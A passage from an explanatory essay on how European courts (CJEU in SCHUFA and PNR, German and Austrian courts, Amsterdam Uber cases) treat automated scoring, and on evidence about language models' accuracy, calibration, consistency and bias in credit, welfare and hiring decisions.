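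If the supplier's engineers update the model without telling the unit, there is human intervention of a kind, and the Court did not specify whose intervention counts. But it expects the unit to set and review the criteria, and the unit cannot review a change it does not know about. For example, an update could make the model treat cash payments as twice as suspicious. Like the municipality, the unit would need a contract that fixes the model version.

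The memory makes the third version self-learning, even if its weights never change. It stores notes on earlier cases and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. After two drug couriers have booked through the same travel agency, it may save a note about the agency, and Anna's score rises because she booked there too. No official decided that this should count against her. Paragraph 194 concerns changes to the assessment process and to the weight of the criteria, and both have changed here. The unit could avoid the problem by clearing the memory after each case, or by having an official approve every note before the model can use it. The notes would at least be in plain language, so a judge could read them.

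On the opacity reading, all three versions depend on whether someone can show what caused Anna's score. As with the loan, the model's own paragraph of reasons does not prove what caused it. Thönnes thinks future AI systems might give satisfactory reasons for their recommendations. Kuşkonmaz doubts that technical transparency alone would satisfy the Court, because the judges were concerned with whether people can challenge the authority in practice. An explanation would therefore have to help Anna's lawyer show that the match was wrong or discriminatory.

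Anna's name could also change the score by suggesting her ethnic origin, as it could in her benefit file. The unit could remove names before it runs the model, but her route or contact details might still reveal her origin.

The unit would also gain less from a language model than a lender would, because language models are especially good at reading free text and the Court left very little of it in the data. The directive lists "general remarks" among the information that airlines send. The Court found this phrase too vague and allowed only the details listed beside it about unaccompanied minors, such as their names, ages and guardians. In 2017 it had objected to a similar free-text field in the Canadian agreement.

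### How far the ruling reaches beyond policing

Paragraph 194 interprets the word "pre-determined" in the PNR Directive. The GDPR does not require pre-determined criteria, so the judgment does not forbid Anna's lender from using a self-learning system. The lender would still have to give her the safeguards and information the GDPR requires.

The opacity argument could apply beyond passenger screening, because it rests on the Charter's right to a remedy. The Charter binds public authorities whenever they apply EU law. A municipality that scores benefit claimants processes their data under the GDPR, so a claimant could argue that an unexplained score leaves them without an effective remedy. The argument is weaker against a private lender, which the Court did not have in mind, but a judge could still consider the argument when deciding how much explanation the GDPR requires.

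Commentators have mostly applied the ruling to other security systems. Kuşkonmaz expects a "domino effect" on EU databases such as ETIAS, the travel authorisation system that checks visa-exempt visitors against risk indicators. Kuşkonmaz reports that the EU border agency Frontex has denied that ETIAS is an AI system. Thönnes and Vavoula apply the Court's standards to a proposed EU law on detecting child sexual abuse material online.

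### The German ruling on police data analysis

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) cited paragraph 195 in a judgment on police software. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had allowed their police to link separate databases and analyse them automatically to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse did so thousands of times a year on a platform called hessenDATA, according to the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Hamburg had not yet used its power. The American company Palantir supplies the software, according to Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023).

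The files in Hesse also covered people who had only witnessed a crime or been in a traffic accident. The state's interior ministry told the court that nobody in them was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

The court held that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to control one's personal data. The laws set almost no limits on the data or the methods, yet they did not require an identifiable danger, meaning specific facts that point to a foreseeable kind of incident and to particular people. The court struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep a restricted version of its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

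German police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If a law allows the police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, it must explicitly rule out such systems, even if the police configure the software cautiously. Like the Dutch judges in the SyRI case, the German court assessed what the law permitted, not just what the software could do at the time.

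A language model with fixed weights would probably be harder to justify in Germany than under paragraph 194. The German court used "self-learning systems" to mean AI in general. It was worried that complex systems "increasingly detach themselves from the human programming" as they learn, and a language model has already gone through that process before its weights are fixed. The court added that even rigidly programmed software can be largely impossible for its users and the people it affects to scrutinize.

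The requirements also depend on what the police ask the model to do. The court considered it an especially serious interference for a machine to assess how dangerous a particular person is, and a much milder one for it to search for matching records. Police who asked a language model to rate how dangerous Anna is from 0 to 100 would therefore face the strictest requirements, whether or not the model counts as self-learning. They would need much less justification to have it find every report that mentions her number plate.

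## Whether language models score people accurately and consistently enough

The courts wanted scoring systems to be reliable as well as open to checking. European law sets three separate accuracy requirements, and a system can meet one but fail another.

### What the law means by accuracy

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires the data in Anna's file to be correct, however good the lender's model is. A language model can introduce errors into the file, for example if it summarises her letter wrongly and the lender stores the summary.

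The CJEU (2023) quoted Recital 71, which is about sound statistical method, in *SCHUFA*. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, describes scoring as a statistical method for predicting "the probability of future behaviour". A lender can check the accuracy of these predictions by comparing them with what borrowers later do.

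In the passenger cases the Court was concerned with wrong matches, though it tolerated a system that mostly produced them.

The Court of Justice asked for reliable models, regular reviews and human re-examination, and the judges in The Hague wanted a validation they could check, but none of the rulings sets a numerical threshold. A municipality therefore has to measure how often its system is wrong and be ready to defend the result in court.

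### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are right, the positive predictive value or PPV, depends on three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For a system that looks for benefit fraud, sensitivity is the share of fraudulent files it flags, specificity is the share of non-fraudulent files it does not flag, and prevalence is the share of all files that are fraudulent.

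Suppose a municipality runs 10,000 files through a model, 1% of them are fraudulent, and sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The model flags 95 of the 100 fraudulent files and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of its 590 flags, about 16%, are correct, although the supplier could truthfully advertise the system as 95% accurate.

The main reason is that fraud is rare, as terrorists are among air passengers. If 22% of a lender's borrowers default, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity is right about 84% of the time when it flags someone. The municipality's flags would be right about 49% of the time if specificity rose to 99%, but catching the last five fraudsters would barely help. This applies equally to scorecards and human investigators, so a language model improves the PPV only if it is better at telling honest files from fraudulent ones.

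### Language models against ordinary credit models

On credit data, language models have so far scored people less accurately than the statistical models lenders already use. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees. The study trained the forest on 24,000 credit card clients and gave Claude twelve solved examples in its prompt. Both systems then predicted which of 2,000 other clients would default. The counts below follow from the rates the study reports.

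| System | Defaulters caught, of 442 | Reliable clients wrongly flagged, of 1,558 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 165 | 82 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 209 | 189 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given the forest's estimate | 217 | 169 | 0.78 |

AUC measures how well a system ranks clients by risk. It is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen client who paid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

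Claude caught more defaulters than the forest, but it also wrongly flagged more than twice as many reliable clients. A lender can get the same effect from a forest by lowering its cut-off. In a side experiment with a larger test group, Datta and Prahallad repeated the defaulters in the forest's training data, and the forest then caught 56% of defaulters, against Claude's 47%. The forest also had the higher AUC, which is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on the cut-off. Claude's AUC came close to the forest's only when its prompt included the forest's own estimate.

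Claude's error rates would be far too high for detecting benefit fraud. If 100 of 10,000 files were fraudulent, a system with those rates would flag about 47 fraudsters and 1,200 honest people, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. This is only an illustration, since the study did not test fraud detection.

Smaller language models do even worse without solved examples. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used records from the American platform LendingClub to predict who would repay a loan. LightGBM, another conventional model, reached an AUC of 0.73, while three small open language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

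A language model's accuracy on one task is weak evidence that it will be accurate on another. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested older models on 31 datasets in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72, but its results ranged from above 0.9 to no better than chance. When they asked it to predict different facts from the same dataset, its performance varied almost as much as it did across all the data. A lender whose model predicts missed payments well would have to test it again before using it to predict fraud, even among the same customers.

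### Calibration

Anna's lender could ask the model for her probability of default instead of a score out of 100. The model would then need to be calibrated. In a medical example from *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), about 20% of the patients given a risk of 20% should go on to have the predicted event. A model can rank people correctly without being calibrated. In the invented example below, a model has sorted 1,000 borrowers into three groups.

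| Stated risk of default | Borrowers | Defaults if calibrated | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 20 (4%) |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 36 (12%) |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60 (30%) |

The ranking is right because the groups with a higher stated risk default more often. But a lender that refuses everyone with a stated risk above 20% would turn away the middle group, of whom only 12% default. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual risk, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.144.

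Ren and colleagues found median errors of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. On many tasks the estimates were consistently too high or consistently too low, as in the table. The way a lender asks for an estimate also matters. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) reports that models trained to follow instructions were overconfident when researchers calculated the risk from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, and much better calibrated when asked to state a number.

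Newer models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean. That test measured question answering, though, and a model that is well calibrated there may still misjudge a borrower.

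*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to credit scoring. Data on real borrowers show who defaulted but not how likely each borrower was to default, so the researchers simulated companies using rules with known probabilities and described each one in a short memo. One memo describes a healthcare business with strong cash flow that earns 80.7% of its revenue from three customers, and its exact risk of default is 12.3%. Of 16 models that each saw 25 solved examples, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities for credit. The paper also notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving everyone the average risk, but the lender would then learn nothing about Anna in particular.

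### The same file, scored twice

At a temperature of zero, Anna should get the same score every time, but in practice she may not. A September 2025 post by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, explains why. A provider's computers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size changes with demand. The batch size affects the order in which the computers add numbers, and because they round their results, a different order can change the last digits. If "58" and "62" are almost equally likely, that small change can decide which score Anna gets, so her loan could depend on how busy the provider's computers were.

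Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All the runs matched once its engineers made the calculation independent of batch size. Morph, which sells AI coding tools, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

Small variations of this kind do not change the outcome for most people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a test in which Jev, a model built to output probabilities, judged the same answers five times. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case its average probability was between 40% and 60%. Luna, a language model, was less consistent and repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 judgments. Such variations are most likely to change the outcome for an applicant like Anna, whose score is close to the threshold.

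The worst results come from a task much like a welfare office's. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs of real homeless households in St. Louis and turned the answers into a ranking by vulnerability. They produced two rankings with each of two models. The correlations between the paired rankings were only 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Each ranking used a random 40% of the possible pairs, which may explain a little of the difference. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, so current ones may well do better.

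A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 résumés through four open-weight models, 20 times each at temperature zero. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked the same model for a yes or no, it recommended the engineer every time.

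The order of the applicants matters too. When Roy and colleagues gave four models pairs of résumés, all four chose the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. With two of the models, the weaker candidate was more likely to win when listed second. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a small advantage for whoever came first in a list of four. An employer can avoid the problem by scoring people one at a time, or by trying every order and averaging the results.

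Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the instructions in two ways for part of their hiring test. The difference in average scores between applicants with Black and White names did not change. This is reassuring, but individual applicants' scores could still have changed.

### Names and neighbourhoods

In 2023 Anthropic researchers found that a language model's decisions favoured women and minorities (Tamkin and colleagues, cited in Vohra and Ravikiran). Later tests show that the direction of the bias depends on the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black American name and the other a typically White one. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up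 to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reversed the bias, but they tested only one model from 2023, and the Anthropic study had already found decisions favouring minorities that year.

In the most current test of bias based on names, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models recognised nearly all the obvious tests as fairness tests, so they might have behaved better than they would in real use. However, the disguised rankings showed no significant gap either, and the models rarely identified those as fairness tests unless the question suggested it. The study could have missed small gaps in the lending and emergency rankings.

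Results were much worse in an American mortgage test that varied the applicant's neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) presented each of 8,373 real applications twice, once with its original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics did not reliably reduce the gap, and some anti-bias prompts widened it.

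All four models in that study were small, and the prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which a European lender would have little reason to do. The test therefore does not show that a model would infer that share from Anna's address. But Llama 3.1 8B is also the model that favoured Black names most strongly in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues. A municipality that tested such a model by changing only the names in its files could conclude that it favours minorities, and then use it without noticing that it treats minority neighbourhoods more harshly. A test of names alone would not be enough for passenger screening, because the Court of Justice's ban on discrimination there includes indirect discrimination.

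Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. But GPT-OSS-120B, which had scored one résumé 85 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, scored it 55 for Nadar and 78 for Duraisamy after the researchers removed two qualifications. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the average showed no effect. The researchers picked these examples afterwards, and ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the difference. Still, a 23-point gap is more than enough to lose someone an interview, and a statistical test for group bias would not detect it.

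### What engineers can fix

If a supplier replaces the model and the lender keeps its threshold of 60, the lender's policy changes without anyone deciding to change it. Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated each model's own yes and no recommendations. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two other models, so a score of 55 would be high enough with the first and far too low with the others. The lender can prevent such a change by fixing the model version in its contract.

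Deterministic software makes a score reproducible. If Anna sues, the lender can run her file again in front of an expert and get the same score of 55. But the score can still be arbitrary, because a trivial change to her letter might raise it to 62.

Averaging several runs reduces the random variation in a score. With the invented probabilities from Anna's first application, her expected score is 56.4 and single runs have a standard deviation of about 3.7. The average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 3.7 / √25, or about 0.7, so she would almost never reach 60 by luck, but the lender pays for 25 runs instead of one. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the runs share, such as a bias against her neighbourhood.

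Recalibration corrects probabilities that are too high or too low. One common method, Platt scaling, uses cases with known outcomes to fit two numbers, a and b, in the formula

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

In *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models' answers, recalibrating with about 100 labelled cases was enough to cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050. Conventional models also need recalibration. *CredWise* (2026) reports that it reduced the error of XGBoost, a popular credit model, from 0.286 to 0.059. Even then, by a standard measure of error, XGBoost's predictions were only about 4% better than giving every borrower the average default rate, and recalibration does not change how the model ranks borrowers.

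It also requires data on outcomes, which is hard to get for decisions like these. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A municipality that checks 100 random benefit files will find about one case of fraud if the rate is 1%, which is far too few to fit a curve.

Gaps between groups are harder to fix reliably. The lender can leave names and neighbourhoods out of the prompt, and researchers can sometimes reduce bias by editing a model's internals, but the lender needs to test the model again on its own cases after each change.

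None of these measures makes the model better at predicting who will repay, which requires better information or better training. Datta and Prahallad gave Claude the same columns of figures as the forest, and they note that free text might have added something. The best reason for Anna's lender to use a language model is that it can read her letter, but their comparison did not test that ability.

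## December 2023: when a score already counts as the decision

A lender that wants to know whether Anna will repay can buy a score from a credit agency. If the lender then refuses her a loan, both companies have an excuse for not explaining why, because the agency did not refuse her and the lender did not calculate the score. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA*, its first ruling on Article 22.

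### A refused loan and a secret formula

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong.

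SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, as the CJEU (2023) recounts. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each counted, because these were trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. Her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating such a score is already an automated decision.

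### From "score" to "decision"

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, partly because Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that it can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. In one paragraph, the Court found that the second condition, that the decision be solely automated, was met because SCHUFA's software produces the score and this is profiling. For the third condition, a significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low.

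A score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court says the score must play "a determining role". The authentic German text uses *maßgeblich* for both phrases, although the English versions suggest different thresholds. The German word is closer to "decisive" than to "influential".

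The Court asked whether a person took part in calculating the score, and then how far the bank relied on it. On a narrower reading, a judge would ask whether a person took part in refusing the loan. Under the Court's approach, the score may be an automated decision even if a clerk at the bank thinks about each application.

The Court read "decision" broadly to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic involved. The bank might have to, but it generally does not have the information. A diagram in Blasek (2025) shows the result, with the bank, the agency and the supervisory authority each turning the person away without a full explanation.

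The judgment also settled the old dispute with the banks by calling Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if the person never invokes it. A score that lenders draw on strongly is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

### Doubts about the German scoring law

SCHUFA's most obvious exception was a national law, Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. It permits businesses to use a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that the data are relevant and the data do not consist only of addresses. The judges in Wiesbaden had "serious doubts" about this provision because it regulates how businesses use a score, not how agencies calculate one.

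The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 is compatible with EU law. If it is not, SCHUFA has no legal basis for its scoring and automatically breaches the prohibition. Any national law that authorises such scoring must turn Recital 71's standards on statistical method, errors and discrimination into duties, and must include at least the safeguards of Article 22(3). The Court did not list an explanation of the decision among those safeguards.

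A lender that uses a language model would have difficulty complying with Section 31. A scorecard's designers can show statistically that missed payments predict default. Anna's lender would have to show that whatever in her letter affects the model's output also predicts default.

### One score, two buyers

Suppose an agency sends Anna's score to two banks. One automatically refuses anyone below a cut-off, and the other treats the score as one consideration among many. Genicot points out that the same score then counts as a decision at the first bank but not at the second. The agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it knows how a buyer will use the score. Employers and insurers buy credit scores too, and may use them differently from banks.

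Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how buyers use the scores. Genicot's proposal would be easier to apply, but the Court's answer explicitly depends on what the buyer does with the score. An agency could also reduce the uncertainty about whether its scores count as decisions by using its contracts to require buyers to report whether they use a cut-off and how often they depart from it.

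The word "strongly" remains vague. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes what the judges in Wiesbaden found, and the Court did not present it as a minimum. It is unclear from the judgment whether a bank that follows the score in 70% of cases draws strongly on it.

### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Two weeks later, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied the test to a public employment service. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) also covers this step. The service had developed a statistical system, AMAS, to estimate how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period, from data such as age group, gender, education, health impairments and care responsibilities. AMAS sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. It left out motivation, debts, addiction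 and housing problems, which advisers were supposed to discuss with the person.

The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, before its use was to become mandatory. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because advisers had the final say. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It reasoned that the bank in *SCHUFA* had also had the final say, and that a separation between score and decision that may be "purely formal" does not take the score outside Article 22. Training advisers to question the result might show that they did not rely on AMAS alone, but it did not rule out that AMAS was decisive.

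The Austrian judges extended *SCHUFA* to a case in which the employment service both calculated the score and used it, so no second company was involved and no information was missing. If other courts follow them, a lender cannot avoid the test by running its own model.

The ruling did not establish that AMAS was unlawful. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had made no findings about what else advisers considered and how much those factors counted. On 1 September 2025 it ruled for the employment service again. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, every assessment followed a personal interview, and advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also monitored how often advisers changed scores, so that managers could step in if someone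 routinely accepted them.

These are good safeguards, but most of them show how the service wanted its advisers to work. The share of scores that advisers changed, and whether job seekers then got different support, would be more direct evidence of how strongly advisers drew on AMAS. The group a job seeker was placed in mattered because people with low prospects had no access to expensive specialist training.

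The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already had to delete the data by the time it won, and that the AMAS project is over.

### Proving that the score decided something

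Later cases have mostly depended on evidence. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A bad score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court considered that possibility enough to require the agency to explain the score. The agency objected that it should not have to do so merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to a decision.

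The judges agreed with the agency. The man is entitled to an explanation only if a court finds a concrete decision about him, establishes that the score was decisive for that decision, and identifies how the decision affected him. The lower court had not found such a decision, so the judges overturned its judgment, seven years after the company looked up the score.

German appeal courts had ruled similarly in 2025. The higher regional court in Nuremberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility or abstract danger of influence is not enough to make a score an automated decision. The Munich court held in *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025) that a score has no effect on a person if no third party sees it. In a second case, the Munich court found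 no basis for a general ban on scoring (OLG München, 2025).

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then overturned four judgments on SCHUFA scores on 21 October 2026 and sent the cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). The earlier judgments had favoured consumers (*BGH-Urteil zum Schufa-Score*, 2026). The key question is whether a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score (Nicolas, *SCHUFA-Urteil*, 2026). SCHUFA owes the four people no further information for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on proof (René Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026).

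These courts have followed the wording of *SCHUFA*, under which the outcome depends on what the third party did, but they have partly reopened the gap that the Court of Justice wanted to close. Anna cannot easily prove how her lender used a score, because the cut-off and the clerk's notes are on the lender's computers. The strengthened position on proof could therefore matter more to her than the definition of "strongly". The test may also change. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a new request for a ruling on automated credit scoring, and the Commission has proposed rewording Article 22.

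### Four ways to use a language model

Anna's lender gives a clerk her file along with the model's numerical score. If the clerk refuses 96% of applicants who score below 60, that looks like "almost all cases", even though the clerk may be judging them to be bad risks from the same files the model used, rather than following the score.

The lender can find out which it is because a language model's score for the same file varies at random. It takes copies of old borderline files that sometimes score above 60 and sometimes below, and shows each file to a clerk with one of its scores, chosen at random. Suppose clerks refuse 90% of the files when the score they see is below 60, and 20% when it is above. The two sets of files are alike on average, so the score shown changes the outcome for about 70 files in 100. This lender draws strongly on the score, even if its clerks seem to read the files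 carefully.

Such a test shows a general pattern, but the Austrian judges want a finding about one decision. So Anna would need the record of her own case, including the score the clerk saw, the documents the clerk opened, and any reason the clerk gave.

An employer asks a model to rank 200 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. For the other 180, the ranking is the decision because nobody looks at their applications, however carefully the recruiter reads the top 20. The top 20 may be in a different position if the recruiter ignores their order and judges them on interviews.

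An applicant ranked 150th would therefore have a stronger case than one who came fifth and was rejected after an interview. The employer's records should show which applications anyone opened and how many people outside the top 20 were interviewed. If there were none in a year, the recruiter draws strongly on the model. An employer could defend itself better if the recruiter also read a random sample of the lower-ranked applications and sometimes invited people from that sample to interview.

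Anna missed two loan payments while she was in hospital, and she explains this in her letter. The model summarises her file for the clerk, mentioning the missed payments but leaving out her hospital stay. The clerk reads the summary and refuses the loan.

This is the hardest of the four uses to fit into the test. The summary contains no score, ranking or recommendation, and the clerk did make the decision. If every summary that influenced someone counted as a decision, Article 22 would cover a great deal of ordinary office software. But the model determined which facts the clerk could weigh. A clerk can rely entirely on a summary without noticing, whereas a clerk who sees a score at least knows it is somebody's judgement.

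The lender could give the summary to some clerks and the whole file to others. If those with the summary refuse Anna and those with the letter lend to her, the omission decided the case. The log may also show that the clerk never opened the letter. A judge who had both pieces of evidence could reasonably apply *SCHUFA*, since the Court was determined to prevent circumvention. If Anna has neither, she would do better to rely on her right to a copy of her data. If the lender stored the summary, she can compare it with her letter and demand a correction.

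**An agent that closes the case.** A municipality uses a language model as an agent, meaning it can take actions as well as write text. The model asks Anna for three payslips to support her housing benefit claim, receives two, and closes the claim when the deadline passes. No official is involved who could have drawn strongly on the model's output. The closure is itself the decision, and Anna loses the benefit.

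Closing Anna's incomplete file leaves her without money until a new application succeeds, though the municipality might argue that the closure is only a procedural step and that she can apply again. The agent also chose which documents to demand. If the third payslip was unnecessary, the request for it effectively decided the claim.

The test does matter if an official approves the agent's closures, perhaps from a weekly list. The municipality would need to show how many closures officials reversed, how long they spent on each, and whether they could see what Anna had uploaded. If an official approved 300 closures in ten minutes and reversed none, the agent made those decisions. The municipality would then need a law that authorises such decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw no such authorisation in the statute governing Austria's employment service, even though that statute allowed the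 service to process the data.

### Lender, vendor or developer

Anna's lender may rent scoring software from a vendor, whose product sends her file to a general-purpose model run by a third company, the developer. Each of the three might say that another is responsible.

The lender is a controller because it decides to rate applicants and to refuse those who score too low. In *SCHUFA*, the Wiesbaden court asked about a score that one controller passes to "a third-party controller", so a vendor can also be a controller, but the lender keeps its duties.

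Whether the vendor is a controller depends on what it does. If it only runs the lender's prompt on the lender's instructions, it is a processor, and the score is the lender's own. If it writes the prompt, chooses the criteria and sells the same creditworthiness rating to 40 lenders, it looks very much like SCHUFA. A contract that calls it a processor would not settle its legal status, because under the GDPR a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller.

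Such a vendor would need its own exception from the prohibition whenever a lender draws strongly on its rating. It has no contract with Anna. The contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", so the vendor could argue that her dealings with the lender are enough, but the Court did not examine this point. Anna could also complain about both companies at once. In a case before Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a single complaint under Article 22 named a credit agency and an energy company.

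The developer is usually a processor, working for the vendor or the lender. It did not decide to rate borrowers and has no interest in whether Anna gets a loan. If the lender runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer never receives her data and is neither controller nor processor. A developer that keeps her file to train future models for its own purposes is the controller for that training, but this does not make it responsible for the refusal.

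Building a general model does not make the developer a controller, because it is not a decision to process Anna's loan application. This holds even though training determines how much a missed payment counts, which is part of how the model evaluates Anna. A spreadsheet company, to which a developer might compare itself, has no such influence over its customers' formulas.

Making the developer responsible would also help Anna less than making SCHUFA responsible helped OQ. SCHUFA knew which factors it had used and how much each counted but refused to disclose them, so the Court could close the gap in OQ's protection by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA. With a language model, the lender has the file, the vendor may have the prompt and the developer has the weights, but none of them can look up why Anna got 55. Whichever company owes her the explanation has to produce it by experiment, so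 a lender that buys the score from outside needs a contract that lets it rerun her file.

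## 2023 to 2026: what counts as human review, and whether it corrects errors

An official who approves 300 closures in ten minutes has plainly not reviewed them. A company is harder to judge when its staff look into cases but it cannot show how well they do so. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with that problem on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

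### Why two employees were not enough

Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. It told all four that its decision was final, but described the suspected behaviour to only one of them, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers lost significant income and that Uber had no personal contact with them. The drivers wanted to know what data and reasoning Uber had used. If the decisions were solely automated, Uber had to explain the logic involved.

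Uber said its deactivations of drivers were not fully automated. According to Uber, its software only raised the suspicion, a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side.

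The judges found only that Uber had not proved the employees were careful and qualified. A lender that refuses Anna's loan therefore gains little by having two clerks sign the refusal, unless it can also show who they are, what they read and what they could have changed.

In the two other cases the drivers asked about more routine software. According to WageIndicator, one case concerned Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers, setting fares in advance and calculating average ratings, and the other concerned Ola's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and the way it allocates journeys. A single ride matters little to a driver, but the allocation software affects drivers more because it assigns all their rides. The court treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud as automated decisions.

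Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, in a dispute over the dismissal of two drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

### The €825 million fine

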